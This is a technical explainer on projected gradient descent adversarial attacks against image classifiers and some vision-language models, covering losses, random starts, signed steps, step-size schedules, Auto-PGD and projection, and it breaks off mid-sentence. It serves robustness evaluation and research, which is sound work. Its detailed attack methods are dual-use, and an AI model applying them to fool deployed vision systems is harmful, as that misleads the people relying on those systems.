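# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack, and why its first direction can miss nearby adversarial examples

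## What the attack searches for

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds small changes to an input that make a trained classifier give a wrong answer. It starts close to an image that the model classifies correctly, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, pulls back any pixel that has moved too far, and repeats. Researchers use it mostly to test models. They attack a model on a set of images and report the share it still classifies correctly as its robustness. This figure can be too high, because a run can start moving towards a wrong answer that no permitted change will produce and miss another that a permitted change could easily produce.

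### The classifier and the permitted changes

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values, x, and computes one raw score for each class on its list. These scores are the logits, z_j for class j. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order of the scores. If y is the true class and z_j is the logit for class j, the gap to class j is z_y − z_j, and the model is wrong when any gap is negative. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. Softmax gives cat about 87%, dog 12% and truck under 2%. The gap to dog is 2 and the gap to truck is 4, and an attacker has to make only one of these gaps negative.

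The attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean input x that the model classifies correctly. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if it lies within an allowed distance of x and the model misclassifies it. The usual limit lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε (the ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring sign). The set of all such perturbations is called the ε-ball, although its shape is a cube with sides of length 2ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this allows a shift of up to 8 levels in either direction.

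*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than this unit, 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes. A change of eight levels is well above that size but still hard to see. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes even changes of up to 16 levels as a small noise, if people perceive them at all. ε is kept small so that the right answer stays the same everywhere in the ball and any other answer is a mistake.

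A threat model is a full statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) makes it the first requirement of any serious test, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. In the standard PGD test, the attacker wants the model to output any wrong class, may use any δ in the ε-ball, and knows everything about the model, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). The weights let the attacker compute a gradient, which is how fast the model's error would change with each pixel. Real attackers may know much less, but a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with partial knowledge, while the reverse does not hold.

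The ε-ball is the weaker part of this threat model, as Carlini and colleagues concede, because attackers outside a laboratory don't have to limit their changes to 8 levels per pixel. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under such tiny changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones too. The test is therefore much better at showing that a model is vulnerable in practice than at showing that it is robust.

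### From a yes-or-no question to a loss

Checking every image in the ball around x would in principle settle whether it contains an adversarial example, but there are too many to check. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With up to 17 permitted levels for each number, the ball at 8/255 holds up to 10^3780 different images. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

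The attacker therefore treats the search as a problem of maximisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one would match the attack's goal exactly, but a tiny change to a pixel almost never flips the answer, so the gradient of this loss is zero nearly everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner faced the same problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where they called the condition of misclassification "highly non-linear" and listed seven smoother functions to replace it.

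Such a stand-in is a surrogate loss. Two of them account for most of the literature, and Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, write both in terms of logits:

cross-entropy loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

margin loss = max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y

Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on and that PGD usually uses, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, which is minus the smallest gap. For the cat photograph above, the cross-entropy loss is 0.14 and the margin loss is −2. The cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−gap_j)), so every wrong class contributes to it, and those with smaller gaps contribute more, while the margin loss depends only on the closest wrong class.

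The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, but cross-entropy has no single threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability and the model must be right. If it is above log C, where C is the number of classes, the true class has less than 1/C of the probability and the model must be wrong. With ten classes, log C is about 2.3. Between these two values, the model can be right or wrong. For example, with three classes and the true class listed first, logits of 2, 1.9 and 1.9 give a loss of 1.03 and a correct answer, while logits of 2, 2.1 and −5 give a loss of 0.74 and a wrong one. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore miss a point with a lower loss where the model is wrong.

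Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) chose the margin loss, reasoning that logits respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do and are therefore easier to optimise.

The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" by convention because optimisation methods usually minimise something. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard, described the procedure as descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss itself. Gowal and colleagues note in a footnote that their steps are really gradient ascent, but they keep the acronym.

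### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the model misclassifies x + δ and that no pixel has changed by more than ε. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because the search visited only a handful of points in an enormous ball. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that the attack cannot guarantee that the ball contains no adversarial examples, and that a stronger attack might find one.

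The same asymmetry applies to the robust accuracy that researchers report, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If it classifies 500 out of 1,000 attacked images correctly, its true robust accuracy is at most 50% and could be as low as zero. Every attack yields such an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it.

In the conference version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues (2018) report that a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With ε at 8 levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% after twenty. The network and the ball were the same for all three attacks, and only the effort of the search changed. These results don't rule out an accuracy below 45.8% under a stronger search.

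Sometimes the drop is far larger. PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack its inventors had used, but Uesato and colleagues brought it below 10% with a stronger one. They call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk "obscurity", meaning that the model has adversarial examples the attack does not find. In the same study, the network of Mądry and colleagues started at 47% and did not fall as far, and the stronger attacks showed only that its true robust accuracy is below 47%. Heavy computation does not guarantee an accurate figure either. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that an intensive version of PGD and a different attack gave bounds more than 22 points apart on the same network for handwritten digits.

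Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound. If a verifier proves that the ball around x contains no adversarial examples, no later attack can find one there. According to Carlini and colleagues, though, such proofs were often computationally infeasible even for networks of modest size, and worked best on networks designed to be provable. For most models, the attack's upper bound is the only figure available. A missed adversarial example always makes the model look more robust than it is, and nothing in the results reveals the error.

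### From one step to projected gradient descent

The oldest ancestor of PGD takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances, and that an attacker can therefore compute the gradient once, at the clean image, and move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

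The fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass through the network. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, it gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presented the method as evidence for its linear explanation and as a fast way to generate training examples. Carlini and colleagues later warned against using it as the only test, since a network can learn to resist this single step while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

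Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step, starting at the clean image and changing each pixel by one brightness level per step. After every step, their iterated version clips any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value. At ε = 8 levels, it takes ten steps. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against a network called Inception v3. The single step cut accuracy roughly in half even at the smallest ε, and the iterated version fooled the network more often than the single step when ε was below 48 levels. Small steps let the attack recompute the gradient after each one, which matters wherever the network is less linear than the one-step argument assumes.

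What Mądry and colleagues added to the attack itself was small: each run begins at a random point in the ball instead of at the clean image. Even that had a precedent, which they credit, in a one-step attack with a random perturbation in front. Their larger contribution was to place the attack inside a single formula for training:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

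The symbol θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights so that even the worst perturbation does little harm. If the attack misses adversarial examples, the model trains on the wrong examples and then passes a test that misses the same ones. Mądry and colleagues thought this risk was modest. After an experiment with very many random starts, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture is about how high the loss gets, and the logits above show that finding a high loss is not quite the same as finding a misclassification.

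The whole attack fits in one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts at x₀, a random point in the ball around x. Each step moves every pixel by the step size α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The sign pattern at x₀ is the run's first direction. After each step, the projection, Proj, returns any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of 2 pixel levels each, within a ball of radius 8. Testers with more time can add restarts, which are further runs on the same image from new random points, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network.

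PGD remains the routine first test in 2025 and 2026, now often on models that do more than classify images. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a study of robot-control models, applies PGD to the camera images of the OpenVLA model and repeats the test with a gradient-free attack to rule out an artefact of PGD. *PDA* (2026) tests a defence for vision-language models first with PGD at 2/255 to 8/255, then with attacks tailored to the defence's random components. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two open vision-language models on 500 questions about photographs. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision. The Llama baseline is suspect, since Meta reports 75.2% on the full set of questions, and the paper attributes the shortfall mainly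 to its own setup. At 128/255, a budget large enough to turn any photograph uniform grey, Llama's accuracy under attack was 37.4%, higher than at 8/255. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot rise with the budget on the same questions. Some of the difference may be noise from a sample of 500, and the rest is due to adversarial examples that PGD did not find.

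## The random start and the signed gradient step

### Where a run starts

PGD can start at the clean image, at a random point inside the ball, or at a random corner of the ball. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, has a switch for choosing between the first two. With the random start off, it runs the iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues, and with it on, it runs the attack of Mądry and colleagues, which first changes each colour value by a random amount, uniform between −ε and ε. To start at a corner, the attacker changes every value by exactly ε, up or down with equal probability. This is called Bernoulli noise, after the distribution of a coin toss.

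The noise does almost no damage by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient, so on average it neither raises nor lowers the loss. Single draws deviate only slightly from that average. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had gradients of equal size, adding ε or −ε to each value at random would typically change the loss about 1/55 as much as choosing every sign to raise it, because the random contributions mostly cancel. Training on noise is a correspondingly weak defence. A handwritten-digit network trained on images with ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of the images made with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network with ordinary training.

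The noise does provide a different gradient. The gradient at the clean image can be misleading, and *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case. A network trained against the single-step attack had 92.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the same attack raised it to 96.9%. Twenty steps of PGD brought the accuracy to zero, so adversarial examples were still plentiful. This is called gradient masking, which means that the gradient near an image gives no useful information about nearby adversarial examples.

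In this case, though, the small steps helped more than the random start. Seven small steps from the clean image cut the accuracy to 0.8%, and adding the random start brought it to 0.4%. Across the fourteen CIFAR-10 networks in the same comparison, adding a random start to the seven-step attack lowered the accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and for two networks it raised the accuracy slightly. On handwritten digits, the random start made the attack weaker for five of the seven networks. A likely reason is that a short run has to use some of its steps to undo the noise.

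The start matters more when it determines which direction the run takes. Gowal and colleagues construct a toy problem with a single input value, where only one direction leads to a misclassification inside the ball. In the harder version, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time, so a single start has about a 13% chance. The gradient leads the wrong way from most starting points, including the clean input, so a run that starts at the clean input always fails. Repeating that run wouldn't help, because without random noise every run is identical.

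Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on real networks from 100,000 random points around single images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles between them close to 90°, but their losses were very similar. Random starts therefore vary the perturbation, but in this experiment they did not record which wrong class each run approached.

Sriramanan and colleagues prefer corners for two reasons. First, a corner is farther from the clean image, where they expect gradients to be more reliable. When ε is 8 levels, corner noise changes every pixel value by 8, while uniform noise changes each by 4 on average. Second, the corners correspond one to one with the possible sign patterns of a gradient, so corner noise samples these patterns evenly. They report that corner noise strengthened their 100-step attack, although no row in their table of variants isolates its effect.

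### Why every pixel moves by the same amount

After the start, the attack has to turn a gradient into a step. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current point, with one component for each colour value, and let s be a small step. If the loss is close to linear over that distance, then

L(x + s) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i s_i

Suppose that no value may change by more than α in one step. The attacker can then choose each s_i separately. The term g_i s_i is at most α|g_i|, and it reaches this maximum when s_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size α. The best step and the gain it brings are therefore

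s = α · sign(g), gain = α Σ_i |g_i| = α‖g‖₁

The last expression is the step size multiplied by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain adversarial examples. If the gradient has n components with average size m, the gain is αmn. It grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than α, so a large number of invisible changes can produce a large gain.

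For a linear model with two classes, this argument is exact. A single step of size ε gives the worst perturbation in the ball, and in their test on handwritten 3s and 7s it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With more classes, they note, usually no single perturbation aligns with every class's weights, so the gradient has to favour some classes over others.

The step uses the sign of the gradient because the attack limits the change to each input value separately. If the attacker limits the Euclidean length of the step instead, the best step is proportional to the gradient. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the value with the largest absolute gradient. The CleverHans library does not support PGD with this last limit because each step would change only one pixel.

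The signed step keeps the sign of each gradient component and discards its size. For g = (2, −0.5, 0.0001), the step is (α, −α, α), so the third value moves as far as the first, although the loss is 20,000 times less sensitive to it. The gain is 2.5001α, of which the third value contributes 0.0001α. Scaling the raw gradient until its largest entry equals α gives the step (α, −0.25α, 0.00005α) and a gain of about 2.125α. The signed step gains 18% more under the same limit, nearly all of it from the second value, which the raw gradient moves only a quarter as far as the limit allows. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the Fast Gradient Value method, an attack that also uses the raw gradient but places no limit on individual pixels and can produce larger local changes.

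The signed step also doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, whereas a raw-gradient step shrinks in proportion to it. This matters for cross-entropy, whose gradient becomes tiny when the model is very confident in the right answer. If an attack used raw gradients and a fixed step size, the measured robust accuracy could be high only because the attack had barely moved the input.

The signed step cannot move a pixel when the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to single-precision arithmetic, which cannot represent numbers much smaller than 2⁻¹²⁷. The probability of a wrong class falls that low when its logit is about 88 below that of the true class. For one CIFAR-10 network they tested, almost every component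 of the gradient was zero. An attack on its cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a combination of four attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's predictions, made PGD much more effective.

### Where the linear approximation fails

In a linear model, moving the third value in the example by the full α does not lower the loss, but on a curved loss it can. Suppose that moving this value by s changes the loss by 0.0001s − 0.01s². The gradient at s = 0 is positive, so the attack moves the value up, but the loss peaks at s = 0.005. A step of 2 lowers the loss by about 0.04, which is 200 times the gain that the linear formula predicts. If most of an image's thousands of values have tiny gradients, most of the movement in a signed step goes into values whose gradient may change sign a short distance away.

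The gradient at the clean image can also point away from adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with this gradient was negative, so under the linear approximation they should have lowered the loss. The perturbations that PGD found also aligned less well with the gradient as they grew. Small steps can follow a curved path as long as the loss keeps rising, but they give no information about a higher loss beyond a dip.

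The derivation therefore justifies using the sign for one small step, but does not explain why it should still do better over many steps. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) write in *WITCHcraft* that the advantage over raw gradients has puzzled researchers since its discovery. They suggest that the abrupt changes of sign may help the attack escape from places where the gradient is small and the loss is not yet high.

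### Momentum, Adam and random step sizes

Several methods replace the plain signed step with one that uses earlier gradients. Momentum adds part of the previous movement or gradient to the new one, so a pixel moves further when its gradient is consistent than when it is erratic. Adam, an optimiser often used to train networks, keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A pixel moves by nearly the full step size if its gradient keeps the same sign, but hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping, because the average gradient is then close to zero.

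Momentum and Adam don't change the first direction. At the first step, momentum has no earlier gradients to accumulate. Adam divides each component of the gradient by its absolute value plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, which leaves approximately the sign. These methods can take a different path later, but if the first gradient points towards a class that no permitted change will produce, they all start by moving towards that class.

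Gowal and colleagues got the most consistent results with Adam, which was also less sensitive to the choice of step size. Signed gradient steps were more efficient on some models, such as those whose internal units saturate, meaning that their output levels off for large inputs. Sriramanan and colleagues found a small difference in favour of signed steps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a widely used method of robust training, their attack reduced accuracy to 53.29% with signed steps and 53.66% with Adam, even after they tuned Adam's settings. A gap of 0.37 points on one network is not enough to show which optimiser is better in general.

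More importantly, Gowal and colleagues found that the usual settings (signed gradients, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step size of about ε/10) were "*always*" sub-optimal in a year of tests on four image collections and several kinds of network. They start instead from Adam, the margin loss and a step size that shrinks during the run, but stress that these settings also need tuning for each case. With tuning, ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of the digit network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.21%, low enough to have ranked first on the public leaderboard for attacks on that network. Because the two sets of settings differ in optimiser, loss and step size, the finding does not show how much each change contributes.

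Chiang and colleagues' WITCHcraft attack keeps the gradient signs but randomizes the step size. At every step, each pixel gets its own step size, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2a, with mean a. With a fixed step size, a pixel can get stuck in a cycle of jumping past its best value and back again. Random step sizes break such cycles without needing extra gradients.

On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 0.031, twenty steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and twenty steps of WITCHcraft reduced it to 45.92%. After a hundred steps, the results were almost the same, at 45.29% for PGD and 45.20% for WITCHcraft. Ten restarts of twenty-step PGD gave 45.21%, but took up to twice as much computation as a hundred steps. On handwritten digits, WITCHcraft kept its advantage, reducing accuracy to 91.68% in a hundred steps, while PGD reached 91.91% in five hundred. Some of the gain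 comes from comparing WITCHcraft with untuned PGD, since Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning the fixed step improved PGD on the CIFAR-10 network.

### Step size and reach

The step size limits how much of the ball a run can cover. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel must change by 16 levels to get from one side of the ball to the other, which takes eight steps. From the clean image, it takes four steps to reach either side.

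Mądry and colleagues used seven steps in training, one too few to cross the ball from one limit to the other. Suppose a pixel's gradient stays positive throughout the run. With a uniform start, one pixel value in eight begins more than 14 levels below the upper limit and cannot reach it. With a corner start, half of the values begin at the lower limit and stop two levels short of the upper one. The default settings in CleverHans also fall short, because ten steps of 0.05 cover a distance of 0.5 in a ball 0.6 wide.

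These are best cases because they assume that the sign never changes. If the sign flipped at random, the steps would mostly cancel, and the typical distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. Seven steps of two levels would then typically move a pixel about five levels.

A larger step lets pixels move far enough, but with less precision. Until a pixel hits a limit, moving it two levels at a time restricts it to values two levels apart. If the best value lies between two of these, the run can't settle on it.

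The largest step in the range is 2ε, the full width of the ball. One such step carries a pixel from any starting point to a limit or past it, and the projection returns any pixel that overshoots to the limit (pixels near black or white can stop earlier, because brightness has its own range). After one step the whole image is at a corner of the ball, and its perturbation is the first direction multiplied by ε. The starting noise then affects the result only through its effect on the first direction. With steps of 2/255, traces of the noise can remain for several steps.

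CleverHans stops with an error if the step size is larger than ε. Sriramanan and colleagues deliberately start with 2ε in their 100-step attack on CIFAR-10, then divide the step size by ten at step 60 and again at step 85. With ε at 8 levels, the step sizes are 16, 1.6 and 0.16 levels. The loss tends to swing up and down until the first cut, but they found that the attack needs this long period of large steps to explore the ball before settling on a region. Gowal and colleagues also cut the step size tenfold twice, halfway and three quarters of the way through the run. Their initial step size for Adam is 0.1, more than three times an ε of 8/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

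### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD to time step size reductions by the progress of the loss, rather than making them at fixed points in the run. The user chooses only the number of steps, and the attack starts with a step size of 2ε.

The attack reviews its progress at set checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and the intervals then shrink by three percentage points at a time until they reach 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

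- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size was the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then.

For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. The second condition catches runs that keep revisiting the same points, since a repeating cycle of three increases and one large drop would always satisfy the 75% rule.

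Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because a more local search makes most sense near the best candidate. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, the step shrinks by a factor of 256 over the run, from 16 levels to a sixteenth of a level at ε = 8/255. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, combining 75% of the usual projected step with 25% of the previous movement to get each new point.

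Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on four robust networks, two for digits and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to level off early and stay below Auto-PGD's. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same rapid levelling-off. The fixed step causes at least part of it, so a flat loss curve is poor evidence that a run has found the highest loss in the ball.

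A larger test ran every attack on 43 networks with 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD left a lower accuracy than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions were networks on which a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect these defences make the gradient unreliable, so an attack with such large steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

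With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the margin loss, the figures were 50.42% and 49.46%. Auto-PGD's step rule therefore lowered the measured accuracy by about one point, while switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered it by more than four.

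## Projection back into the perturbation ball

A signed step moves every pixel value by α, whether or not that value has room to move. Projection then replaces the new point u with the nearest allowed point:

Proj(u) = the z in S that minimises Σ_i (u_i − z_i)²

S, the set of allowed images, contains every image in the ε-ball around the clean image x whose values are all in the valid range, from 0 to 255 in whole brightness levels. If u is already in S, projection leaves it unchanged.

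### Two clamps

For the ℓ∞ ball, both limits apply to each value separately, and the squared distance is a sum over values. The attack can therefore find the nearest allowed setting for each value on its own. A value inside its interval stays put, and a value outside moves to the closer end. This operation is a clamp:

clamp(v, a, b) = min(max(v, a), b)

In the code of Sriramanan and colleagues, the attack clamps twice, first to the ball and then to the pixel range:

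δ ← clamp(δ, −ε, ε)

δ ← clamp(x + δ, 0, 255) − x

The second clamp, to the valid range, cannot push a value past the ε limit. The clean value x_i is already in the valid range, so this clamp can only move a value closer to x_i. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) merges the two limits into one interval per value, from max(x_i − ε, 0) to min(x_i + ε, 255), which gives the same result.

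Here is one full iteration for three pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 2:

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image x | 128 | 253 | 40 |
| Perturbation δ before the step | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | + | − |
| δ after the step | 9 | 3 | −7 |
| δ after the clamp to ±8 | 8 | 3 | −7 |
| δ after the clamp to 0–255 | 8 | 2 | −7 |
| New image x + δ | 136 | 255 | 33 |

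The first value moves one level instead of two because it reaches the ε limit. The second also moves only one level, because 253 + 3 would exceed the maximum pixel value of 255. The third moves the full two levels. If the gradient signs stay the same, the next iteration gives (8, 2, −8), and after that nothing moves until a sign changes.

Clamping can shorten or cancel a value's move but cannot reverse it. If the loss is close to linear over the step, each move therefore raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, so the projected step as a whole cannot lower it. Here, clamping reduces the gain in loss from 2|g₁| + 2|g₂| + 2|g₃| to |g₁| + |g₂| + 2|g₃|.

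All the numbers in this example are whole levels, but a uniform random start puts most values between levels. Saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds them. Lin and colleagues noticed that rounding could make a successful PGD perturbation fail, so at every step they tested a rounded and clamped copy of the image and continued the attack from the unrounded version.

### Projection for other limits

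If the attacker limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead (the ℓ2 norm), the ball is round, and the nearest point in it lies on the straight line from u to the clean image. Projection then rescales the whole perturbation:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

The perturbation (9, 3, −7) has length 11.8. Rescaling it to the limit of 8 gives (6.1, 2.0, −4.7). This shrinks all three values, whereas the ℓ∞ clamp changed only the one that was over the limit.

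To project onto the ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε, the attack subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. It chooses the amount so that the absolute changes then sum to ε. For example, with ε = 8, the amount is 4, and (9, 3, −7) becomes (5, 0, −3).

For the ℓ1 ball, projecting onto the ball and then clamping to the pixel range can miss the nearest point that satisfies both limits. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) examined two earlier versions of PGD that worked this way. With the same clean values, (128, 253, 40), a limit of 8 and a perturbation of (5, 9, −2), projection onto the ball shrinks each change by up to 3 and gives (2, 6, 0). The second value can rise by only 2 levels before reaching 255, so the clamp leaves (2, 2, 0), which uses 4 of the 8 levels allowed. The nearest point that satisfies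 both limits is (4.5, 2, −1.5), which uses all 8.

Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection never uses less of the budget than the two-stage version, and that under fairly weak conditions it uses strictly more. The two-stage attack therefore cannot reach some allowed images. The exact version takes essentially no more time, since both need on the order of d log d operations for d pixel values. In their tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, the exact projection improved the loss and lowered the robust accuracy in almost every case, slightly for the two older attacks and more for their own.

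The pixel range matters most for ℓ1 because the perturbation limit is so large. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, a common ℓ1 limit is 12, but no single value can change by more than 1. The best ℓ1 step therefore has to change many values, not just the one with the largest gradient. At this limit, it changes more than 24 values on average if the clean values are uniformly random.

For the ℓ∞ ball, PGD computes the exact projection by clamping each coordinate to the ball's interval and to the valid input range, in either order.

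### Values at the limit and runs that repeat

A value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit within a few steps and stays there. As more values reach their limits, projection discards more of each step, and eventually the run may only move back and forth between the same few points.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use this behaviour to save computation. Their version of PGD starts at the clean image and uses a fixed step of ε/4. If the model misclassifies the image after a step, the attack stops and counts as a success. If the model still classifies the image correctly but the perturbation is identical to an earlier one from the same run, the attack stops and counts the image as correctly classified. Otherwise it stores the perturbation and continues.

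Stopping the run when it returns to a perturbation it has already visited does not weaken the attack. Each point depends only on the one before it, so the run would repeat the same loop forever, and the attack has already checked every point on that loop. This argument fails for attacks with momentum, such as Auto-PGD, or with random step sizes, such as WITCHcraft, because two visits to the same point can then lead to different next points.

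If PGD takes steps of ε/4 from the clean image, the perturbation to each value in the image has only nine possible settings between −ε and ε. The number of possible perturbations is therefore finite, and a long enough run must repeat one. But a CIFAR-10 image has 9^3072 possible perturbations, so this alone gives no reason to expect a repeat within a thousand steps.

In practice, repeats often come much sooner. Doldo and colleagues tested twelve robust networks from a public collection, with up to 1,000 steps per image. On one ImageNet network, cycle detection cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million and left the robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. For half of the images that the attack failed on, a run repeated within 82 steps, while the images it succeeded on typically took three. About 29,000 images survived, and 1,000 steps for each of them account for nearly all of the 29.1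 million. Ordinary PGD in this comparison therefore also stopped at the first success, so the saving comes from detecting cycles.

The saving was about 90% on four of the five ImageNet networks and 42% on the fifth. On the seven CIFAR networks, it was over 95% on four, 46% on one and under 2% on two. On those last two, most of the failed runs did not repeat within 1,000 steps, and the extra checks made the attack up to 2% slower. To save memory, the attack stores a short code computed from each perturbation instead of the perturbation itself. Two different perturbations could share a code and end a run wrongly, but the measured accuracy matched that of ordinary PGD on all twelve networks.

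Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary of the ball. They do not report how many values sit at their limits, but one of their examples allows an estimate. In a two-point cycle on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between successive gradient signs settled near 0.7. When every entry is +1 or −1, a similarity of 0.7 means that 85% of the signs agree and 15% differ. A value that receives the same sign at both steps and still returns to where it was must be at its limit. About 85% of the values were therefore stuck at a limit, and the run only moved the other 15% back and forth.

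They illustrate a typical cycle with a two-dimensional drawing. The nearest adversarial example lies outside the ball, the gradient keeps pointing towards it, and the run bounces between two points on the boundary. They describe the clean image as robust, which is true in the drawing but does not follow from the cycle, because the run would bounce between the same two points even if the ball contained an adversarial example on its far side. Once a run enters a cycle, it will never succeed, but a run from a different starting point might.

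A natural use for the saved steps is a new random start. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR networks, with 500 steps per image in total, and it lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. Either few adversarial examples were left to find, or the attack got stuck in similar ways from the new starts.

They also report that plain PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but this comparison is doubtful. On one CIFAR-10 network they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with five restarts, while Sriramanan and colleagues measured 61.81% under the same attack with the same network and loss but only a single run.

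### Penalising the distance outside the ball

Lin and colleagues object to projection because the gradient is calculated without it. The gradient measures how the loss would change if every value could move freely, so following it may lead the attack towards perturbations outside the ball, while the successful perturbations inside the ball lie in other directions.

Their alternative, Constrained Gradient Descent, allows the image to leave the ball during the search and adds a penalty for doing so. The overrun of a value is its distance outside its allowed interval, or zero if it is inside. The attack minimises

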